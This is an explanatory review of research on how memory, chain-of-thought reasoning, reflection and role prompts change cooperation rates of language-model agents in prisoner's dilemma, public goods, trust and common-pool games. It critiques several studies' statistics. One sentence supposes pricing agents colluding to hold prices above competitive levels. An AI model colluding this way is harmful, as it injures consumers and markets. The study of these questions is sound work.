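# How memory, reasoning, reflection, planning and role prompts affect cooperation between language-model agents

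## What is a scaffold, and how is cooperation between agents measured?

A large language model produces text in response to text. On its own it keeps no record of earlier exchanges and takes no actions. Developers turn it into an agent by adding code that describes a situation to it, treats its reply as a decision and carries that decision out. When several agents share an environment, what each one gains depends on what the others do, so researchers describe their interactions with game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent choices. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by whether the agents' goals coincide, conflict or do some of both. Cooperation is hardest to predict in the mixed case, because an agent can benefit itself by making its group worse off. Experimenters study that case with social dilemmas, games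 in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

### The scaffold

A scaffold is the code and prompts around a language model, which control what the model sees, what it remembers and what it has to write before it acts. Here, the "base model" is the model inside the scaffold, as its developer released it, although elsewhere the term often means a model before fine-tuning. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but the two are hard to separate because the running software keeps rebuilding the prompt.

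Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write the arrangement as a formula:

π ≡ LLM(f(o))

Here o is the agent's observation. The scaffolding function f turns it into the text that the model receives, and LLM maps that text to a probability distribution over replies. The policy π is the resulting rule of behaviour. The notation shows only a single observation, but an agent with memory needs more than the latest one. Elsewhere in the paper, a policy takes the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and f can be read as choosing what to pass on from that history. One decision may also take several calls to the model.

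Smith and colleagues used the formula in a 2024 contest on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Teams submitted only f, and every entry ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a stronger model.

### One round of play

Concordia, the simulation software behind that contest, runs a loop typical of the field. As *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes it, a "game master" (a generative model that acts as the referee in a tabletop role-playing game would) sends each agent an observation. The agent's code saves the observation to memory, which the agent's components draw on when they update. The agent replies with an action in plain language. The game master then determines what happened and describes it, and the next observations come from that description.

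*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of shared resources whose prompts give a clear example of a scaffold. Each month, the prompt begins by giving the agent the role of John, a fisherman who shares a lake with four others and wants a good income over many months. It then lists the date and John's "key memories", for instance that the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and asks how much John will catch, with an instruction to think step by step before answering. The code extracts the number from the reply and removes everyone's catch from the lake. The fishermen see each other's catches and talk. Afterwards, one call asks the model what it should remember from the conversation for its planning, and another asks for general insights from its stored memories. The answers can appear among the key memories in a later month.

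All five of the design choices that researchers vary are somewhere in this loop.

Memory determines which past events reach the prompt. The simplest setting is the history length, the number of past rounds that the agent can see. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fixed it at five rounds, while *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied it from zero to 80. A role prompt comes at the top of the text and gives the agent an identity or a disposition. A minimal example is "You are John, a fisherman."

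With chain-of-thought, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, controlled the length of this reasoning by requiring a list with a set number of steps, and asked again whenever the model returned the wrong number. Reasoning models are trained to produce extended reasoning like this without being prompted.

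A reflection step is an extra call in which the agent reviews a decision. Li and Shirado put the model's first answer back into the conversation and added the prompt "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." In GovSim's reflection call, the agent instead reviews stored memories and has no proposed move to reconsider. Experiments on "reflection" may therefore be testing different things.

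Plan notes are intentions and lessons that the agent writes down in one round and sees again in later ones. They depend on memory, because a plan can affect the next round only if the code stores it.

GovSim's standard agent has memory, reasoning, reflection, planning and a role prompt, so researchers cannot tell from its overall score which of them helped. To find out, they need an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed.

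### Three games

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Prisoner’s Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, they face only minor charges. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint silence to joint confession.

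Experiments replace the prison sentences with points. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

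The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each, and each contributes all or none of them to a common project. The project doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all four players. If everyone contributes, the 400 points become 800 and each player gets 200. If nobody does, each keeps 100. A lone free-rider keeps 100 and gets a quarter of 600, for a total of 250. A lone contributor gets a quarter of 200, which is 50.

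| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points pays 50 more in every row, because a contributor's own 100 points turn into 200 and only a quarter of that comes back. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the general rule. A player with endowment e who contributes c receives

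(e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

where N is the size of the group and the multiplier α lies between 1 and N. If α were below 1, contributing would waste resources; if it were above N, contributing would pay for itself and the dilemma would vanish. The size of the temptation depends on α/N. A contributed point returns 0.5 to its owner in Li and Shirado's game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, so with all seven in one pool a contributed token returns only about 0.23. The same cooperation rate in the two games would not mean the same thing.

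In a common-pool resource game, players take from a stock that regrows. In GovSim, the stock is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The group can therefore take half the stock each month indefinitely, which is 10 tons for each of five fishermen when the lake is full. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Five agents who each take 20 tons in the first month end the game with 20 tons each, whereas taking 10 tons a month would have given them 120 tons each over the full twelve months.

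### One-shot, open-ended and fixed-horizon play

In a one-shot game, where the players meet only once, the case for defection is complete. Repeating the game changes it, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The harshest response is the "grim" strategy, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever.

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one. With Affonso's payoffs, steady cooperation with a grim partner earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

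δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the chance of another round is 50%, cooperation and defection are each worth 6 points. Liu and colleagues told their agents that the chance was 99%, which with these payoffs would make cooperation worth 300 points and defection 104.

Cooperation can hold when the threshold is met, but it isn't guaranteed. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments with 2,415 human subjects. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of first-round choices were cooperative where the threshold was met and 14% where it was not. One reason players defect even when the threshold is met is that they doubt their partner will cooperate. If a player thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim or to defect every time, cooperation needs a higher δ to be worthwhile. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's formula raises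 the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6.

In a game known to last ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a self-interested player defects there. Play in round nine then can't affect round ten, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts defection in every round.

Neither people nor language models reliably behave that way. Affonso cites final-round cooperation of 10 to 20% among people. In his own ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game was open-ended than when it had a fixed length, but its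 choices showed no sign of step-by-step reasoning backwards from the last round.

The predicted behavior depends on what the prompt discloses. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, though the prompt gave only the current round number. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95%. The paper's first version scored this against backward induction, but the revision withdrew the comparison because backward induction requires players to know which round is last. Li and Shirado's one-shot prompt has a milder form of the same problem. It states that future interaction "is uncertain", so a model that cooperates may still be acting in its own interest.

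### Cooperation rates and scaffold effects

Cooperation is usually measured by the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents choose the action that benefits the group. Li and Shirado ran 100 separate trials for each condition, which gives a rate near 50% a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Repeated games provide less information than their length suggests, because each choice depends on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times for up to 500 rounds, so their sample is closer to three independent observations than to 1,500.

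Groups with similar average contributions can also behave differently. In the games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where agents could contribute up to 20 tokens, two OpenAI reasoning models had almost the same mean contribution, 9.2 tokens for o1-preview and 9.3 for o3-mini on its low setting. The o1-preview agents were split between givers and free-riders, with 44% of contributions at 15 tokens or more and 51% at 5 or fewer. The o3-mini agents gave about half their tokens almost every time. None of their contributions reached 15 tokens, and only 7% were 5 or fewer.

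Piatti and colleagues report several measures for common-pool games, including how many months the resource survives and what share of harvests exceeds the sustainable level. These two measures can rank agents differently, because a few very large catches are enough to empty a lake. Llama-3-8B agents over-harvested in only 20% of their actions but never got past one month, while Qwen-110B agents over-harvested in 47% and lasted 4.5 months on average.

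A scaffold effect is the cooperation rate with a component minus the rate without it, for the same base model and game. If an agent cooperates in 90% of decisions without a reflection step and 60% with one, the scaffold effect of reflection is −30 points. The model has to stay the same because cooperation rates vary widely between models. Affonso gave 25 models the same prisoner's dilemma prompt and found rates from 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Someone who changed the model and the memory system together could easily mistake a difference between models for an effect of memory. The starting rate also limits how much a component can change cooperation. No component could lower GPT-5 Nano's rate by more than 1.5 points, so finding no effect there would be weak evidence that a component doesn't reduce cooperation.

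A model's effect on cooperation cannot be fully separated from its scaffold's. Even Affonso's figures come from a simple scaffold, a prompt that includes the full history of play, so a model's "own" level of cooperation is its level under some minimal common set-up. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) adds that developers reportedly train some models for use with particular scaffolds. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same company does not isolate the effect of a scaffold, because the training differs too. Li and Shirado assume that such pairs share their foundations, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

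Adding a component to every agent in a group makes the component's effect harder to isolate, because each agent's behaviour changes and so does the behaviour it responds to. A small shift in the first round can also grow over later rounds. Affonso therefore also matched models against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A fixed strategy follows the same rule whatever scaffold the model has.

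None of these measures shows whether the cooperation was desirable. The lone contributor who ends up with 50 points has a perfect cooperation rate, but free-riders exploit unconditional generosity, as Li and Shirado point out. A user would want an agent negotiating for them to stop giving to a partner who never gives back. Society may want even less cooperation in some settings, such as between the two robbers who keep silent or between pricing agents that jointly hold prices above the competitive level.

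## Does more memory help agents cooperate?

Reciprocity depends on memory, because a player who remembers nothing can neither punish defection nor reward cooperation. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that such a player can only follow an unconditional rule, such as cooperating half the time. Very little memory is enough for reciprocity, since tit-for-tat needs only the partner's last move.

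Theorists disagree about whether remembering more than that helps. In the evolutionary models of *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), more memory typically helped cooperation. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) lists other models that agree, but also some in which cooperation peaks at an intermediate memory length and some in which long memory traps players in cycles of punishment. In all these models, the researcher decides how a player uses its record. A language model receives the record as text, so experiments are needed to show how it responds.

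*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how memory affects cooperation between people. In groups of eight, 368 students played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each round with an anonymous, randomly chosen partner. To know how a partner had behaved before, they had to rely on the screen, which showed how the same two people had played in their last zero, one, two, three or four meetings. Cooperation fell to about 10% without a record and ended above 50% with any record. It was highest, at about 60%, when the screen showed the last two meetings, and the difference between showing two and showing four was statistically significant.

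Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. In their model, the chance that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another is

(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

where L is the number of past meetings shown and n is the number in which the partner cooperated. They estimate α at about 0.097 and σ at about 0.30. The second factor rises with L. After a spotless record the model predicts cooperation 70% of the time when L is 1 and 91% when L is 2, because a longer run of cooperation makes the relationship more stable. The first factor falls with L unless the record is spotless, because people react more strongly to defections than to cooperation. A partner who cooperated half the time can expect 80% cooperation at two rounds and 76% at four. At 80 rounds the formula would give less than 1%, but the experiment stopped at four and gives no reason to trust the formula that far out.

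### The Memory Curse experiment

Liu and colleagues ran games of 80 rounds with language models. They report that earlier studies typically used finitely repeated games of no more than ten rounds. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, is an example of this earlier work, in which models played finitely repeated games against each other.

The study used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. Two or three copies of one model played each game. The prompt listed everyone's moves in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and included instructions to maximise the agent's long-run total and to reason in up to 500 words before choosing. Each model played each of four games three times at every memory length, for a total of 756 runs. The paper reports 378,000 reasoning traces, or 500 for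 each run, so play probably continued to the 500-round limit despite the 1% chance of stopping after each round.

The prompt template also tells agents that the other player will see their choice in later rounds, which is false when the history length is zero.

Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 300. In the public goods game, three players each have one point to contribute or keep, and a player who contributes gets 0.5 points back from it, as in Li and Shirado's game.

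In a standard trust game, one person decides whether to hand money to a second, who then decides whether to share the proceeds. In this version, both players choose at once. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only the first player defects, the first gets 20 and the second gets nothing. If only the second defects, the second gets 6 and the first gets 2. The first player therefore gains by defecting against a cooperator, while the second would get 6 points instead of 10. But if the second player expects the first to defect, the second does better to defect too. The second player therefore has reason to cooperate only if they trust the first to pass up the 20 points.

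The traveler's dilemma is named after a story about two travelers who claim compensation for identical lost luggage. In this version, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, with a bonus of 2 for the player who made it and a penalty of 2 for the other. Two players who claim 5 get 5 each, but if one of them claims 4 instead, that player gets 6. If both claim 4, a player who switches to 3 gets 5, and players have the same incentive to undercut each other until both claim 2, the lowest claim allowed.

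Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Two agents who always claimed 4 would score zero on cooperation but earn 80% of the maximum. Llama-4-Scout agents came close to this at a history length of one, cooperating in 0.4% of decisions and earning 4.00 points a round.

### A rise, then often a fall

With no history, agents cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Giving the agents two rounds of history raised cooperation in all 28 combinations, although Llama-3.3-70B had little room to improve in the traveler's dilemma, where it already cooperated 96% of the time. With longer histories, cooperation fell in many combinations and stayed near 100% in others. The table gives six examples, with cooperation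 rates in per cent.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
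| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The falls in cooperation lowered the agents' payoffs. Gemma-3-12B's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 points a round with two rounds of history to 5.19 with 80, not far above the 4 points for constant mutual defection. The same model can react very differently in different games. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell by 85 percentage points in the trust game but did not fall in the prisoner's dilemma.

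The paper's main claim is that longer history reduces cooperation in 18 of 28 settings, which it calls "memory cursed". It calls the other ten "memory immune". Its appendix defines immune settings as keeping at least 95% cooperation at all history lengths and describes cursed ones as showing "severe, monotonic decay". Neither description quite fits the data. If the condition with no history is included, only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma stays above 95%. With two or more rounds of history, nine of the ten immune settings do, and the tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, drops to 90.2% at ten rounds.

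In practice, "cursed" covers every setting outside the immune group, including some where cooperation was low but nearly flat. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate in the trust game went from 37.8% at two rounds to 34.8% at 80. In the traveler's dilemma it went from 25.2% to 16.6%, with almost no change in average payoff (3.10 against 3.09). In the prisoner's dilemma it fell by about 12 points, but the model still cooperated 85% of the time. The other 15 cursed settings all fell by more than 20 points between two and 80 rounds, so "a large decline in 15 of 28" would describe the result more accurately.

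Long memory reduced cooperation mainly in comparison with short memory. Agents cooperated more with 80 rounds of history than with none in 23 of the 28 settings.

The individual figures are also imprecise. GPT-OSS-20B groups with 80 rounds of history contributed 5.2% of the time in the main public goods runs, but 21.2% in what appears to be the same condition in a later experiment, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Variation of this size is far too small to explain a fall of 70 points, but it could often explain a difference of 10.

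### Why cooperation declines

Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because a long record shifts an agent's reasoning from future benefits to past defections. They first looked for this shift by counting words in the reasoning traces. They compared forward-looking terms, such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit", with terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in immune settings and 34% in cursed ones. They also counted cooperative and defensive words using a second pair of lists. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, cooperative words became 57% less frequent as the history grew from two to 80 rounds, but defensive words also became slightly rarer.

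This is weak evidence about causes, because the word counts could result from the agents' choices rather than explain them. The forward-looking list includes "maintain cooperat" and "continue cooperat", which an agent would naturally write when it has already decided to cooperate. Agents in immune settings also had mostly cooperative records to describe.

A better test paired agents with different history lengths in the same game. In the trust game, Llama-4-Scout agents with two rounds of history cooperated 32% of the time, while their partners with 80 rounds cooperated 4% of the time. The agent with more history cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Both agents took part in the same events, so a generally hostile environment can't explain the gap. But the agent with less history was always player 1, and the trust game gives its players different roles.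 No runs swapped the agents' positions, so some of the gap could come from the role.

The public goods game avoids this problem because its three players have identical roles. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with two rounds of history played with two that had 80 rounds, the short-memory agent contributed 38% of the time and the long-memory agents 5%. For Llama-4-Scout, the gap was less than one percentage point. The paper also argues that distrust spreads from long-memory agents to the rest of the group, but Llama-4-Scout is a counterexample. Its groups cooperated 83% of the time with no long-memory agents, 89% with one, 90% with two and 46% with three.

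A long prompt doesn't prevent cooperation by itself. To separate the length of the record from its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, when only the two latest rounds were real, cooperation rose from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 10% to 84% for Gemma-3-12B, but by only about 11 points for Mistral-7B. When 40 rounds were real, Gemma's cooperation fell back to 11%.

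But the invented record also increased cooperation itself, besides removing the harm from old defections. Gemma cooperated 51% of the time when it saw only two real rounds, and adding the 78 false ones raised that by 33 points, to 84%. The false rounds gave the agent evidence that its partner was trustworthy, which should make any player who responds to evidence cooperate more.

In the traveler's dilemma, another version filled the record with a mixture of full cooperation and full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation was 3% under the mixed record and 42% under the purely cooperative one, which again suggests that the record's content affects cooperation. Some results are very noisy. Replacing two of the 80 rounds with invented cooperation seemed to raise Gemma's cooperation from 35% to 82%, but this is more likely to be variation between a few runs than an effect of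 the change.

Removing chain-of-thought reasoning had the most striking results. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of its trust game decisions when it reasoned first and in 100% when it gave only an action. The paper's comparison table shows, for each model, only the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most. Across all 28 settings with 80 rounds of history, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven, and the average difference was about 10 percentage points. In the public goods game, however, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and 0% without it.

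Removing reasoning did not always remove the decline. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B fell by 71.5 points between two and 80 rounds, whether or not it was told to output only an action. One possible reason is that the GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and that instruction may not stop them from reasoning first.

The no-reasoning results also look wrong at a history length of three. Gemma's contribution rate is 79%, compared with 0% at every other length. Llama-3.3-70B's trust game rate is 61%, compared with 100% at every other length above zero. Both values are close to the same model's results with reasoning, so some runs may be in the wrong column.

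Finally, Liu and colleagues tried to change the reasoning style directly. They collected reasoning from the public goods game, used another model to pick out forward-looking examples, and trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 of them using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games not in the training data, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

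The transfer between games is impressive, because a cooperative move has a different label in the traveler's dilemma, so the model can't have just memorised one. But about 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so training on them may have taught the model to cooperate, with forward-looking language as a side effect. The experiment has no comparison group trained on cooperative examples written in another style. Mistral-7B was also an odd choice for testing the memory effect, since it had the smallest declines of any cursed model. Fine-tuning raised its cooperation at two rounds of history as well, from 38% to 92% in the trust game. The fine-tuned agents played only copies of themselves, so it is unknown whether they would stop cooperating with a partner who always defects.

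### Other models and edited memories

These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The version of Mistral-7B used for fine-tuning came out in 2023, and the two newest of the seven, both GPT-OSS models, came out in August 2025. Larger models did not clearly decline less, as GPT-OSS-120B had the largest single decline. Affonso tested much stronger models and showed them their full history, but his games lasted only ten rounds, so that history was never long.

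Hishiki and colleagues used a model from another family, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their simulation, 100 agents moved around a two-dimensional space and played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Cooperation was 90% with no memory, 26% when agents saw their last meeting with each neighbour, 14% with two meetings and 8% with three.

Differences in setup may explain why Liu and colleagues instead found a sharp rise in cooperation with one or two rounds of memory. Hishiki's "memoryless" agents could still see each neighbour's current move and walk away from defectors. Liu's agents lacked that information at zero history, so a better comparison may be with Liu's shortest non-zero records. Hishiki's code also flipped 3% of moves at random, which gave even a friendly group some defections to remember. Each agent had randomly drawn personality scores as well, and when the experimenters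 left these out, cooperation mostly persisted with longer memory. The effect of a record evidently depends on what else is in the scaffold.

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested four models, including two more recent ones, OpenAI's o4-mini and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, against a script that always defects. Late in each 20-round game, they deleted the script's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged. Average cooperation fell in every condition, by 5.1 points when the defections were deleted and by 5.4 when the history was unchanged. They conclude that by this stage agents have settled into a pattern that erasing history cannot undo.

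The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Agents with access to history nearly all cooperated in the first round, before they had seen a defection, and this alone adds about 7 points to their average before the edit. The edits couldn't have affected a comparison group that never saw any history, yet its cooperation still dropped by 0.7 to 6 points depending on the edit, which is as large as the differences the paper interprets. Agents also have no good reason to return to cooperation with a partner who defects every time. The experiment shows more clearly that agents with memory reacted quickly to defection. In the unedited condition, their cooperation fell from 100% to 4% after one defection.

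None of these experiments tests the effect of a long history on the strongest models available in late 2026, so it is not known whether those models would show the decline.

### Trimming and summarising history

A developer who sees cooperation decay in a long-running system can easily try showing the agents fewer rounds of history. Liu and colleagues' results make this worth testing, but they don't identify a safe length. Gemma-3-12B's public goods contributions rose from 0% with one round of history to 74% with two, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 100% to 51% in the trust game. Developers have to find the right length by testing their own model and task.

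Trimming can also leave an agent open to exploitation, so its owner might prefer a longer memory. An agent that sees only two rounds can't recognise a partner who defects every fourth round, because each defection soon drops out of its memory. The main experiment couldn't reveal this weakness, since every partner was a copy of the same model with the same memory. The mixed public goods game gives a sense of how much an exploited agent can lose. All three players receive the same share of the pool, so the GPT-OSS-20B agent that contributed 38% of the time earned about 0.33 points a round less than each of its partners, who contributed 5%.

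A summary might avoid some of this trade-off. It could give the partner's overall cooperation rate and last few moves, which would preserve the evidence of habitual defection without repeating every old defection in every prompt. The format of the history, such as a table or a narrative, may also matter. Liu and colleagues suggest summarisation and selective forgetting as future work but tested neither. The invented records they used would not suit a real system, because an agent with a false history of cooperation would keep trusting a partner who cheats.

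Developers would also need to check what other information about earlier play is in the prompt. Half of the agents that Monoli and colleagues tested wrote reflections during the game, and the edits left those in place. An agent could still read its own earlier advice to defect, even after the edits removed every record of a defection.

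## Does reasoning before acting make agents less cooperative?

When Liu and colleagues removed chain-of-thought from agents with long memories, cooperation rose in most settings, although one model stopped contributing. Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that models that reason more cooperate less.

Researchers mean different things by "more reasoning", and the results depend on which they test. Some prompt an ordinary model to write out steps before it answers. Others turn on extended thinking, a mode in which the same model reasons at length before it replies. Many compare a reasoning model with a different model from the same company. Only the first two methods keep the base model fixed and so measure a scaffold effect.

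### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

Li and Shirado took their question from a study in which people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who decided slowly. Psychologists still dispute what that finding means. Li and Shirado looked for a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials of the one-shot public goods game when it answered directly. Requiring five or six reasoning steps reduced cooperation by about 60%, and adding more steps did not restore it. With 15 steps, the cooperation rate was 33%, which is 63 percentage points lower than with direct answers.

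Reflection had a similar effect. When the model had to reconsider its first answer after seeing it again, cooperation fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, to about 41%, because the difference between two counts out of 100 would be a whole number of percentage points.

The trials with reasoning steps also required answers in JSON, a structured data format, while the other trials allowed plain text. A change of format can alter a model's choices, but it is probably not the main cause of the drop in cooperation, because cooperation fell almost as far in the reflection trials, which used plain text.

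One of the five-step answers gives a better clue. GPT-4o clarified its objective, went through the consequences of cooperating and of defecting, and compared them. Its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o added this selfish goal itself while reasoning, since the prompt only gave the payoffs, described both preferable strategies and trust as uncertain, and asked for a choice.

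These effects are large, but they come from one model playing one game.

### Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones

Li and Shirado next compared four pairs of models, all from 2024 or early 2025. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and decided how many to give to a partner who had none. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could keep 100 points or give them to its partner, who would receive double. The table shows the average gift in the dictator game and the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials of the other two games.

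| Model | Dictator game (points given) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

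The reasoning version was less generous in every pair and every game, but the gap varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the OpenAI and Google pairs differed by 76 to 98 points. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemma trials, so R1 had little room to cooperate less. V3's result also shows that a model can defect without training in extended reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only case where both rows describe the same model, with thinking off and on. Its cooperation could have fallen much further with thinking on, but it dropped only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. The very large gaps all come from pairs of differently trained models.

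Reasoning models enforced norms less often in one comparison but not in another. In another game, a model could give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 59 for the reasoning model o1. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished in all 100, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. They ran each of the five possible mixtures 100 times and did not tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat. Groups with only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups with only o1 agents earned 740.

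These totals look too low for the o1 groups, since four players who never contributed would keep 4,000 points between them over ten rounds. The figures make sense if they are the group's gain above 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and 40 contributions are possible, so the o1 agents would have contributed 18.5% of the time, which matches the rate of about 20% in the paper. With the 4,000 points included, the totals would be 4,740 for the o1 groups and 7,932 for the others, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference between the published figures.

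In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents initially contributed 95% of the time and the o1 agents 20%. GPT-4o's rate then fell and o1's rose, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Within a mixed group, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they put less into the pool but took an equal share of it. But groups earned less as the number of o1 agents in them increased.

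### A public goods game with punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested a wider range of models in a more complicated game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed rewards and punishments. It then contributed between 0 and 20 tokens to its group's pool. Members of the group that allowed rewards and punishments could then spend up to 20 more tokens on them. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the target. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

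| Model | Mean contribution | Contributions of 15 or more | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

The paper's headline claim that reasoning models become free-riders is true of o1-mini, whose contributions collapsed over the 15 rounds, but not of o3-mini at low and medium effort, which hardly ever free-rode.

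The headline also leaves out that o3-mini contributed more when it was set to reason more. Its mean contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as the effort setting increased. This is the only comparison in the experiment that varies the amount of reasoning within the same model, and it goes against the paper's conclusion. It is weak evidence, though, because the high setting had only one run, while the others had five.

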